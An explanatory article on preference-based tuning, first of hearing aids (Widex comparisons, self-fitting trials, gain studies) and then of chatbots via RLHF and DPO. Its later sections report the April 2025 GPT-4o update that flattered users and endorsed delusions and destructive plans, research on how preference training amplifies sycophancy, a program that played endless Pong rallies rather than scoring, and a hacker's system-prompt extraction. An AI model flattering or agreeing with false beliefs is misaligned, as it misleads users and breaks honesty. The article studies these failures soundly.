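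In the new method, the two versions of a sentence can differ in several bands at once. The listener picks one or answers "same", and the algorithm uses that answer as evidence about every band. It estimates a separate preference curve for each band and combines the highest points of the five curves. Eight levels form 28 pairs, so 28 comparisons are enough to cover every pair of levels in all five bands.

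Eight listeners with mild to moderate hearing loss each finished in under ten minutes. All preferred the tuned setting to the prescribed one, choosing it six times as often on average. They recognized words in noise about as well with either setting, though 25 words per setting are too few to detect a small drop in recognition.

The independence assumption can lead to the wrong combination. Suppose a listener's utility is 5 with no boost, 4 with bass and treble both boosted, 3 with only the bass boosted and 0 with only the treble boosted, which sounds harsh. Boosting the bass gives an average utility of 3.5 across the two treble settings, compared with 2.5 for leaving it alone. Boosting the treble gives an average of 2 across the two bass settings, compared with 4 for leaving it alone. Tuning each band separately would therefore boost only the bass, for a utility of 3, although the listener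 would be happiest with no boost.

Ni and colleagues tested the assumption only on simulated listeners. Each one had a single ideal gain curve and preferred whichever option was more similar to it. Moving any band toward its ideal level generally helps such a listener, so the simulated listeners largely satisfy the assumption by design. Real listeners may care about overall loudness or the balance between bass and treble, both of which depend on several bands together.

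The gains the method chose give some reason for doubt. For one listener, it changed the five neighboring bands by +6, −9, +6, −6 and +3 dB. Few people would ask for such a zigzag, and independent errors in each band would easily produce one. Errors are likely because identifying one setting in 32,768 takes 15 bits, and 28 answers carry at most about that much even at 90% accuracy. The tuned settings were also nearly 3 dB above the prescription on average across bands and listeners, so some of the preference may have been for louder sound, which a volume control could provide.

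### Inconsistent answers and fatigue

None of these studies measured fatigue, although the sessions were long enough to cause it. Each participant in Widex's blind test made 240 comparisons, plus practice, in a visit of about two hours, and the Iowa listeners made 420. If the Iowa team spread the four repetitions of each pair across the session, their data could show whether listeners became less consistent toward the end.

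There is better evidence of inconsistency. The Iowa group measured it directly by repeating the pairs. In one Widex test, the search failed to converge for two of ten people, and in another it probably failed for two of 20. Jensen and colleagues infer the failures in the second test from the poor ratings, and they suggest that the task may be too mentally demanding for some people. One of these two listeners was 83, the oldest in the study, but the other was 71, about the average age. Widex has since added an indicator of whether the search has converged, so a person who gets a poor result can see that the search, rather than their hearing, may be the problem.

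The number of comparisons has also become more flexible. Widex used earlier users' answers to work out how much more improvement to expect at each stage of the search. According to Balling and colleagues, later versions allow up to 24 comparisons but often stop much sooner.

### From the laboratory to daily life

The best gain depends on what the person wants to hear, which a microphone can't detect. Balling and colleagues give the example of a hearing-aid user on a park bench beside a playground. The same sound reaches the aid whether the person wants to shut out the noise and work, read while staying aware of the surroundings, or listen for a child.

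In later versions of the app, owners say where they are and what they want to hear before comparing settings. *Effects of personalizing hearing-aid parameter settings using a real-time machine-learning approach* (Jensen, Balling and Nielsen, 2019) analyzed 13,813 settings that 5,448 people had saved with these labels. Home was by far the most common place. Conversation, television, noise reduction and music made up 82% of the listening goals. Only 1.8% were phone calls, which matter to users but leave little opportunity to compare sounds. The data therefore underrepresent situations in which people need help but are too busy to make comparisons.

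Laboratory results may not carry over to these situations. Widex's blind test found no benefit for clarity, yet owners have saved thousands of settings for conversation. Balling and colleagues think this shows that the settings help people follow speech in noise. Owners tune only when something sounds wrong, whereas the laboratory participants had to tune every scene, including those that already sounded fine. That difference could explain the discrepancy, as could the satisfaction of having made the setting oneself, which the blind test was designed to exclude.

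A stronger test compares the same people's preferences in the laboratory and in daily life. Dahlquist, Larsson and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting individual hearing-aid preference in the field using laboratory paired comparisons*, gave 20 people with hearing loss two gain settings to use for two weeks, without telling them which was which. Participants recorded in a diary which setting they preferred in each situation, and they also compared the two in the laboratory. Each person's laboratory answers can therefore be checked against their own diary. Widex's evidence doesn't allow this, because its laboratory participants and its anonymous owners were different people.

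Asking for comparisons during daily life avoids the problem but spreads them over a longer time. Vyas and colleagues describe an earlier phone-based system that needed about 200 comparisons over four weeks to learn when a user wanted directional microphones and noise suppression.

Widex has since added an option that takes a single comparison. For each activity, Balling and colleagues fitted a model to 32,000 comparisons from many users, drew 10,000 plausible sets of preferences from it and grouped the settings that best suited each set. For transport, all the settings fell into one group, with everything turned down. The largest group held 68% of the settings for parties, but only 37% for watching television. The model appears to pool everyone's answers, so a large group may mean only that the average preference is clear, and individuals could still differ widely. The app offers owners two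 settings drawn from the main groups for their activity, and they can choose one or start the full search.

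## Self-fitted and audiologist-fitted hearing aids in randomized trials

Since October 2022, American adults with mild to moderate hearing loss have been able to buy hearing aids over the counter and fit them themselves. Several randomized trials have tested whether people who fit their own aids end up worse off, but "self-fitting" covers very different procedures. Some users choose the sound they like best, while others take a hearing test in an app, which computes the gain without asking what they prefer.

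### A hearing test in an app

In *Effectiveness of an Over-the-Counter Self-fitting Hearing Aid*, De Sousa, Manchaiah and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 64 adults in South Africa either to fit a hearing aid themselves or to have an audiologist fit the same model. The 32 self-fitters received the aids in retail packaging and followed instructions in a phone app, with no help from the researchers. The app used the aids to find the quietest tones each person could hear at six frequencies, and a proprietary algorithm set the gain from the results. For the other 32, audiologists measured hearing in a soundproof booth, set the gain with the standard NAL-NL2 prescription formula, and used a microphone in the ear canal to check that it was within 5 dB of the target. The self-fitters thus tested their own hearing, but their preferences played no part in the initial fitting.

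For two weeks, neither group could get help with adjustments. Participants rated their everyday listening difficulties with and without the aids, on a scale from 1% to 99%. Difficulty fell by an average of 28.1 points among the self-fitters and 17.8 in the audiologists' group. The 95% confidence interval for the 10.3-point difference ran from 0.1 to 20.5, barely excluding zero. Then 21 people in the audiologists' group asked for and received fine-tuning, while two self-fitters asked for remote support. After six weeks, the reductions were 30.1 points among the self-fitters and 21.4 in the audiologists' group, and the difference was no longer significant.

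De Sousa and colleagues think the fine-tuning probably made the two groups' results more alike. But the gap shrank only from 10.3 to 8.7 points, and the trial could barely detect a gap of 10.3, so it had little chance of detecting one of 8.7. The published averages and spreads imply an interval of about −2 to 20 points for the gap at six weeks, so self-fitting could still have a large advantage.

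On a test of understanding speech in noise, however, 20 people in the audiologists' group had improved by more than the test's margin of error after six weeks, compared with 14 self-fitters, though the average improvements did not differ significantly. The self-fitted aids gave less high-frequency gain, which De Sousa and colleagues suggest may have made them more comfortable at first. That could explain why the self-fitters reported fewer difficulties without understanding more speech. Participants also knew which group they were in, and more of the self-fitters had worn hearing aids before (11, compared with six). *Over-the-counter hearing aids and integrated health-monitoring sensors* (Itatani and Zavaglia, 2026) reports that the self-fitters were again no worse off after eight months, but only 44 of the 64 participants took part in that follow-up.

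### A choice of four presets

*P-CHAT OTC Trial* (Humes, Dhar and colleagues, 2025) tested two self-fitting methods on a much larger group of 584 adults aged 50 to 79 at four sites in Illinois and Texas. None had tried hearing aids before, and all were willing to pay $650 for a pair. Everyone received the same aids. Audiologists fitted one group, and the other two groups used a tablet app. According to Northwestern University, which ran the trial, app users listened to speech, music and common sounds through four preprogrammed settings and picked the one that sounded best. The presets differed in loudness for one app group and in bass and treble for the other, according to the trial's registration, Northwestern University's *P-CHAT*.

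These users did choose by preference, but from only four presets. That choice supplies at most two bits of information, while identifying one setting in Widex's A/B search takes 11 bits. The table shows how far reported listening difficulties fell, as measured by a longer version of the questionnaire used in the South African trial.

| Fitting method | People at start | Benefit at 6 weeks | Benefit at 6 months | People measured at 6 months |
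|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiologist | 190 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 166 (87%) |
| Presets differing in loudness | 193 | 16.8 | 16.3 | 148 (77%) |
| Presets differing in bass and treble | 201 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 151 (75%) |

This was a *noninferiority* trial, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse a new method could be and still be acceptable, then check whether the data rule out a larger loss. Both self-fitting methods passed. Judging by the published intervals, the six-month results rule out a loss of more than about 3 points, or a fifth of the benefit in the audiologists' group.

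Dropout weakens this result somewhat. About a quarter of the self-fitters had no six-month measurement, compared with an eighth of the audiologists' group, and people whose aids suited them badly may have been more likely to drop out. On the pessimistic assumption that everyone without a measurement got no benefit, the averages would be 13.5 points for the audiologists' group and 12.5 and 11.5 for the self-fitters, a modest lead for professional fitting.

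*Comparison of Direct to Consumer Delivery Models for Hearing Devices* (Dhar and Humes, 2026) reports that the participants were also volunteers who had learned of the trial through advertisements or word of mouth. They had passed a test of mental ability, and someone who buys an aid at a pharmacy may need more help than they did. Itatani and Zavaglia report that in usability studies, many older adults struggled to fit their aids without mistakes.

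A trial led by Wu offered a similar choice but had a different result. Its self-directed users picked one of four presets at a tablet kiosk, according to HearingTracker, and all participants answered smartphone questions about the situations they were in. The audiologists' group reported more benefit, by about a third of a point on the trial's rating scale, although the self-directed users also benefited. Asking people on the spot may reveal differences they would forget by the time they filled in a questionnaire weeks later. The presets may also have suited Wu's participants less well.

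Preference played a larger part in two smaller studies that Itatani and Zavaglia describe. In a month-long field trial of 75 people, funded by the manufacturer Bose, the self-fitters set their aids by turning two wheels. Their overall gain ended within 1.8 dB of the audiologists' choice on average, and they benefited about as much as people fitted by audiologists. The other study, of 28 people, compared adjusting aids by ear with fitting them from a built-in hearing test. Both approaches gave similar benefit, but people were more satisfied when they had adjusted the sound themselves. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing preference itself, but it was small and short.

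### An average near zero with a wide interval

Albazee, Alismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Fitting Versus Professional-Fitting Hearing Aids*, found seven randomized trials with 1,092 participants. They could combine results for self-reported benefit from six of the trials, with 1,002 participants. The standardized difference between self-fitting and professional fitting was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to 0.46.

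A standardized difference is the gap between two groups divided by the spread among individuals, which lets researchers combine trials that used different questionnaires. In Humes and colleagues' trial, the spread was roughly 13 points, so a difference of 0.44 would be nearly 6 points, or more than a third of the typical benefit. The combined evidence is therefore compatible with self-fitting either reducing people's benefit by a third or increasing it by that much.

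A difference is "not significant" when its interval includes zero, which is more likely when the interval is wide. A comparison of two methods on four people would rarely find a significant difference, even if one method were much worse. To show equivalence, researchers have to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit were 0.2, a conventional value for a small effect, an interval from −0.15 to 0.17 would pass. The actual interval extends to more than twice that limit in both directions.

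More participants alone would not fix this, because results differ between trials. Albazee and colleagues estimate that 89% of this variation is beyond what chance would produce. When results vary this much, the usual way of averaging them gives large and small trials fairly similar weights, so the 584 people in Humes and colleagues' trial count for not much more than the 21 in the smallest one. A large trial can therefore show that its own two methods are noninferior while the combined evidence is inconclusive about self-fitting in general.

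Albazee and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low and warn that it does not show that professional fitting is unnecessary. They found no significant difference in satisfaction or in how much people used their aids, but both differences became significant in favor of professional fitting when they excluded De Sousa and colleagues' trial.

Fewer requests for adjustments do not prove a better fit either. People who see an audiologist at a scheduled visit can easily mention a problem, while self-fitters have to recognize it and seek help on their own.

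### Less treble than the prescription

In *Gain Analysis of Self-Fitting Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids*, Knoetze, Manchaiah and colleagues (2025) had 43 people each fit two of six over-the-counter models, then measured the sound level in their ear canals. The aids generally gave less gain than NAL-NL2 prescribes, and the shortfall was greatest at high frequencies. For speech at a normal level, 76% of the measurements at 250 Hz were within 5 dB of the target, but only 17% at 4,000 Hz. Knoetze and colleagues describe these gains as user-selected, but at least one model, which De Sousa and colleagues used in their trial, computes its gain from a hearing test. Part of the shortfall may therefore be the manufacturers' choice.

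People who choose their gain by ear also often prefer less than the formula prescribes. The Hearing Review's *A Patient Adjusted Fine Tuning Approach for Optimizing the Hearing Aid Response* (2011) cites a review of five studies with 189 people. About half preferred a gain within 2 dB of what an earlier version of the formula prescribed, 46% preferred less, and the remaining 5% or so preferred more.

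The 30 listeners in *Self-Adjusted Amplification Parameters Produce Large Between-Subject Variability and Preserve Speech Intelligibility* varied much more widely. They used a simulated hearing aid with two on-screen wheels. One wheel changed the loudness settings in all nine frequency channels together, and the other shifted the balance between sounds above and below 2,000 Hz. Listeners adjusted the wheels to make a talker's voice as clear as possible, in quiet and in recorded restaurant noise. In quiet, they chose less high-frequency gain than prescribed in 41 of 60 trials and more in the other 19. Across all conditions, their high-frequency gain ranged from 38 dB below the prescription to 16 dB above it. When people repeated an adjustment, 55% of their second settings were within 5 dB of the first and 81% within 10 dB.

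Seventeen of them returned for a test of speech understanding with their own settings and the prescribed ones. In more than 80% of cases, the two scores were within 10 percentage points. Each score was based on 100 words. If both settings worked equally well and scores were near 50%, the two scores would be that close about 84% of the time, so most of the differences could be measurement noise. Wide variation in gain probably did little harm because these listeners had only mild to moderate hearing loss. In quiet, they could hear enough of the speech with almost any setting, and in noisy conditions, the noise limited what they understood.

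One listener was an exception, cutting the high frequencies drastically in one noisy condition and then understanding very little. On another attempt in the same condition, this person had chosen 16.6 dB more high-frequency gain. Repeating the adjustment and comparing the results would have revealed the bad setting, and an app could ask users to do this when a choice is far from the prescription. Bose, which sells self-fitting aids, employed one of the study's four authors and supplied the equipment.

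Self-fitters seem to change their gain little after the first few days. In a second experiment, Knoetze and colleagues measured the gain of 15 first-time users at five points over about a year and found no significant change. New exoskeleton users, by contrast, wanted stronger assistance within hours. The study did not record people's adjustments, and several of the 15 dropped out or missed visits, so a gradual change could have gone undetected. *Variation in preferred gain with experience for hearing aid users* (2008) found that preferences shifted among new users with greater hearing loss, and that the shift was still incomplete after 13 months. A stable setting may therefore mean that the user is content, but some users may have grown used to louder sound without thinking to readjust the aid.

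### Changes too small to hear

People who fit their own hearing aids can set one frequency band several decibels below the prescription without hearing the difference. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer found that typical listeners just noticed a 2 dB change in spoken sentences when it affected all frequencies at once. Changes in a single octave are harder to hear, especially around 4,000 Hz, where the threshold was 9.6 dB and self-fitted aids often miss their targets. A 7 dB shortfall there would fail the audiologist's check, but most listeners would not notice it and so could not use their preferences to correct it.

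Most of the evidence comes from increases in gain, and missing treble may be even harder to detect. *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech-Shaped Noises* (Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer, 2019) cites earlier research suggesting that people are worse at hearing a decrease than an increase. It also reports a pilot attempt to measure thresholds for decreases, from which about a fifth of the results had to be discarded.

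The test sound also affects how small a change listeners can notice. Listeners noticed a change of 1.5 dB across all frequencies, and 2.8 dB in most single bands, when they heard steady noise with the same average mix of frequencies as speech. Speech varies constantly in level and pitch, which probably makes a fixed change in one band harder to notice. A self-fitting app might therefore let users make fine adjustments with steady noise and then check the result with speech, though the setting they choose with noise may not be the one they want for conversation.

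These thresholds describe changes that people notice only some of the time. For self-fitting, where the surroundings may be noisy, Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer recommend steps of about 5 dB. Audiologists' software often allows steps of 1 dB or less. Someone moving a slider one such small step at a time may hear no change and conclude that the slider doesn't work.

### Where people start affects where they stop

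The starting gain influences the final setting even when the differences between starting gains are large enough to hear. *Using Trainable Hearing Aids to Examine Real-World Preferred Gain* (Mueller, Hornsby and Weber, 2008) tested this with aids that gradually adopt the volume their user keeps choosing. Twenty-two experienced users wore them for two periods of 10 to 14 days, starting one period 6 dB above the prescribed gain and the other 6 dB below it. The final gain was about 9 dB greater after the high start than after the low start, so users had removed only about a quarter of the original 12 dB difference. Most of the analysis covers 12 of the 22 users, because the others may have reached the limits of the adjustable range.

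A 9 dB gap is more than four times the smallest change in overall level that listeners notice in speech. The two final volumes would have sounded clearly different side by side, but the users never heard them that way and had to judge the current volume from memory and habit. They were more satisfied with the loudness in the period that started low, so after the high start they apparently kept a volume that suited them less well, although they could have turned it down.

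Keidser, Dillon and Convery (2008), in *The effect of the base line response on self-adjustments*, found a similar effect in the laboratory. Twenty-four listeners adjusted bass, treble and overall gain from two different starting points, and their final settings were biased toward the starting point, especially at low frequencies. Half of the listeners then compared settings within the range they had chosen. Of these, 83% could reliably tell apart the average settings that the two starting points had produced, but only 25% reliably preferred one of them. Listeners with reliable preferences had also been less influenced by the starting point.

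One explanation is that people stop at the first setting that seems good enough. Suppose a listener prefers the prescribed volume but accepts anything within 4.5 dB of it. If the hearing aid starts 6 dB too high, the listener turns it down by 1.5 dB and stops, and if it starts 6 dB too low, the listener turns it up by 1.5 dB. The two final settings are 9 dB apart, as in the trainable-aid experiment, even though the listener's preference is the same in both cases.

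If a listener likes both final settings equally, the starting point doesn't reduce their satisfaction. But whoever chooses the starting point has considerable influence over the outcome, including effects the listener can't easily judge, such as how much speech the aid makes audible. Keidser and colleagues therefore recommend starting from an appropriate prescription. The 30 listeners with the two wheels always did, so their choices may have stayed closer to the prescription than their preferences alone would have taken them. Starting twice from the same place also probably made their repeated settings more alike.

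### A legal ceiling on output

US rules let people adjust over-the-counter aids freely but limit how loud the aids can get. According to Itatani and Zavaglia, the maximum output is 111 dB, or 117 dB for aids with input compression, which reduce their gain as incoming sounds get louder. The rules also require a volume control that users can operate.

The limit applies to the sound leaving the aid and does not restrict the gain directly. With 30 dB of gain, conversation at 65 dB comes out at 95 dB, well below the 111 dB ceiling. Without input compression, a 90 dB noise would come out at 120 dB, so the aid has to hold it to 111 dB. Users therefore keep the gain they chose for all but loud sounds. Widex restricts the controls, allowing at most 6 dB of extra treble to prevent whistling. A fixed limit on gain is simple to implement but would be a clumsy way to prevent excessive loudness, because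 the same gain can be safe with a quiet sound and too much with a loud one.

An output ceiling works well here because the aid can measure and limit the level of a sound before it reaches the ear. The stroke researchers had a harder task because they had to model how each setting would change a patient's walking before they could rule out harmful ones.

However, the ceiling prevents only excessive loudness, and self-fitters more often end up with less gain than prescribed. The ceiling also doesn't protect people whose hearing loss needs medical attention. For them, the rules rely on warnings about signs such as sudden hearing loss or ear pain, but Itatani and Zavaglia point out that buyers may not see the warnings on the package when they research or buy an aid.

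## Training a whole chatbot on preferences, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

When a company trains a chatbot on people's preferences, it changes the chatbot for everyone who uses it, whereas someone tuning a hearing aid changes only one device. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered people. The company had trained the update partly on users' ratings.

### Comparisons, a reward model and a penalty

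The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The team then brought in preferences in three further steps.

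First, the contractors compared answers. For each prompt, they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst.

Second, the team trained a reward model, which reads a prompt and a reply and produces a single number. The difference between two replies' numbers predicts which one a person would choose, using the Bradley–Terry rule with λ fixed at 1. For every pair, training reduces the quantity

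loss = −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen reply one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen reply one point lower. Training therefore corrects the model most when it scores the rejected reply far above the chosen one. Once trained, the reward model can score replies that no person has read.

Third, the chatbot wrote replies to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training program made high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those people compared, so the program also penalized the chatbot for moving far from its starting point. It maximized the average of

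reward(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the chatbot being trained gives reply y, π₀(y) is the same probability before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the original chatbot gives a blunt reply 20% of the time and a soft one 80% of the time, and the reward model scores the blunt reply one point higher, which means people choose it about 73% of the time. The best policy under the formula multiplies each original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 1, the chatbot gives the blunt reply 40% of the time. This rises to 65% with β at 0.5 and 99.98% with β at 0.1. With a weak penalty, the chatbot can therefore give a reply nearly every time even though people prefer it only about three times out of four.

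### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that this calculation also works backward. If training has made a reply more likely, the size of the increase reveals the reward that would have justified it:

reward(y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry rule, which uses only differences between rewards. The chatbot's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model in the loss, and training then needs only the pairs people have judged. Training makes each chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, with the largest changes for pairs that the chatbot still ranks in the wrong order.

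In the example, people chose the blunt reply 73% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1. With β at 0.5, the odds of a blunt reply must grow by a factor of exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, from 1:4 to about 1.85:1. The chatbot is again blunt 65% of the time, but this method uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

In tests on models of up to six billion weights, the direct method did at least as well as reinforcement learning at summarizing text and answering single questions, and was much simpler to run. But it relies on the same comparisons and the same rule for interpreting them, so it inherits any bias in people's choices. It also usually learns from a fixed batch of comparisons, which can be a disadvantage. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that when they collected all the judgments at the start, their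 program sometimes learned to avoid losing points at the video game Pong but not to score, so it played endless rallies. Judgments collected during training would have covered those rallies too.

### From 700 comparisons to 26 million

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The table shows how the number of comparisons has grown since then.

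| Project | Comparisons | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | 700 per task | Mostly contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors |
| InstructGPT | Rankings for 33,000 prompts, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs | About 40 contractors |
| Typical reward model in 2026 | 100,000 to 500,000 pairs | People or a language model |
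| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million pairs | Mostly language models, guided by people |

Counting pairs overstates how much information InstructGPT's contractors provided. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits of information, because many of the pairs follow from the others. Ouyang and colleagues noticed the overlap when their reward model overfitted, or learned the particular examples too closely, after one pass through the shuffled pairs. They fixed the overfitting by processing all the pairs from a ranking together.

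The row for 2026 comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which puts the price of a human comparison at $2 to $5. At that price, a dataset of the usual size would cost $200,000 to $2.5 million. A language model can make the comparisons for about a tenth of the price and agrees with people 85% to 90% of the time.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) went furthest in this direction in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from public sources. People carefully checked a small share of them, using search engines and other tools, and language models labeled more pairs by following those examples. An automatic process then filtered the rest. Most of the "human preferences" in such a dataset are therefore machine predictions of what people would prefer.

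Companies also combine more kinds of reward than they did in 2022. For math and code, a program can often check whether an answer is right, so no person has to judge it. By 2025, OpenAI was training ChatGPT on a weighted mixture of reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the reply.

### Behavior that people recognize but cannot specify

Unlike sliders, preference training can improve behavior that nobody knows how to specify. Christiano and colleagues did not know how to write a formula that rewards a backflip, but they could easily tell which of two clips looked more like one. With 900 such comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

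InstructGPT improved in ways that would be just as hard to put on a slider. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Some of the improvement carried over to tasks that were rare in the training data. More than 96% of that data was in English, but InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code.

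Unwanted habits can spread in the same way. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedged answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. The reward model probably learned to score hedged answers higher in general.

People also can't reward what they don't perceive. The standard scoring for the simulated robots penalizes forceful joint movements. Christiano and colleagues had to remove that penalty because people watching a video can't see the force. Similarly, exoskeleton wearers can't favor a setting for saving energy if it feels no different.

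The other advantage is that a company can pay for a preference dataset once and use it for everyone, whereas each exoskeleton wearer has to spend ten or twenty minutes finding a setting. Even a $2.5 million dataset would come to half a cent for each of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT every week in April 2025. Preference training also takes much less computation than pretraining. InstructGPT's took less than 2% of the computation that had gone into GPT-3.

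### When users want opposite things

Users who share the cost of training one chatbot also share its behavior. Suppose 60% of users always prefer blunt replies, 40% always prefer soft ones, and nothing in their prompts reveals who is who. The reward model will score blunt replies 0.41 points higher, the gap at which the Bradley–Terry rule predicts a 60:40 split. If the chatbot started out giving each kind half the time and β is 0.1, it will end up blunt 98% of the time. Users who prefer soft replies will almost never get them, although they supplied 40% of the preference data.

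Common ways of cleaning the data can make this worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes asking three people about each pair and discarding it if fewer than 70% agree. A two-to-one vote is only 67% agreement, so only unanimous pairs remain. If the raters are a random sample of users, who favor the blunt reply 60:40, all three will prefer the blunt reply 21.6% of the time and the soft one 6.4% of the time, which makes the split in the training data 77:23.

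Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference training ranks options by *Borda count* when people differ in ways the training data doesn't record. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs.

This differs from majority rule. Suppose a third kind of reply is soft but rambling. The 60% rank the replies blunt, soft, rambling, and the 40% rank them soft, rambling, blunt.

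| Reply | Share who prefer it to the first alternative | Share who prefer it to the second alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60% (to soft) | 60% (to rambling) | 60% |
| Soft | 40% (to blunt) | 100% (to rambling) | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% (to blunt) | 0% (to soft) | 20% |

The soft reply now wins, although most people prefer the blunt one. Adding a reply that is nobody's favorite reversed the result, so whoever chooses which replies people compare has some influence over what the chatbot learns.

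Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely claimed to like rambling replies more than soft ones, the soft reply's average would drop to 40% and the blunt reply would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who understand how a company uses their ratings may therefore have a reason to give false ones.

Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each loses one unit of utility from seeing the information, while each low-income student gains 20. Including it would raise average utility by 3.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons would favor leaving it out. Ignoring intensity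 does prevent a small group with extreme preferences from dictating the result. But no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, however many it uses.

If the hidden differences only add random noise that affects all replies alike, preference training does rank replies by their average utility. But noise is hard to tell from real disagreement. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but usually only one of them judged each comparison, so there is little evidence in the data of which disagreements were mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply, where a wide range is a sign that people may disagree. They tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of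 prompts designed to elicit one. Using the low end of the predicted range reduced this to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This helps a company avoid replies that some people would strongly reject, though it doesn't give each group the replies it wants.

### Four days in April 2025

Flattery is a different problem, because the judgments can mislead even when everyone agrees. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to endorse what the user says or feels when facts or good judgment warrant a different response.

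OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon reported that the model praised almost any idea, and according to VentureBeat (2025), it also supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

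OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations. The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

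Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of skills, safety and behavior, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behavior was "slightly off", but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behavior discourage it and staff had discussed the risk. The company gave the favorable results more weight than the few experts' unease and released the update.

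The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a flattering model can do well on all three. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also the kind of signal OpenAI had just added to the training. The stroke patients who tuned a walking aid had the same problem on a smaller scale, since their preferences alone could not show whether a setting made them walk worse.

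### What caused the flattery

OpenAI knows firsthand the dates, the added reward, the test results and the decision to release, but it is more tentative about the cause. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, which would have shown how much they mattered. The Decoder's summary, that OpenAI gave too much influence to thumbs-up signals, is a little firmer than OpenAI's own account.

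A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery (Fortune, 2025). But OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, so the two prompts would differ even if training were the whole cause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the model clearly had different goals from those OpenAI wanted for it. The behavior did conflict with the company's guidelines, but calling it a goal is an interpretation.

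Separate research makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that preference training makes a chatbot more sycophantic when its replies that agree with the user tend to earn higher rewards than those that correct the user. A small gap can have a large effect. If a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement half a point higher than correction, the penalty formula with β at 0.1 raises the rate to 97%.

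They then checked how often public reward models have such a gap. For each question, they added a user's wrong belief to the prompt, generated 64 replies that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on 30% to 40% of the prompts, and correction scored higher on the rest. When they had a chatbot write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, it became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. Preference training therefore pushes toward flattery on only some prompts.

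Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because someone with a false belief will tend to rate replies that agree with it as correct. Thumbs ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts, while InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged replies to other people's prompts. Nobody has tested the conjecture yet, but it would explain why adding user ratings could increase a bias that paid raters had helped to limit.

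### Preference training rebuilt from labeled features

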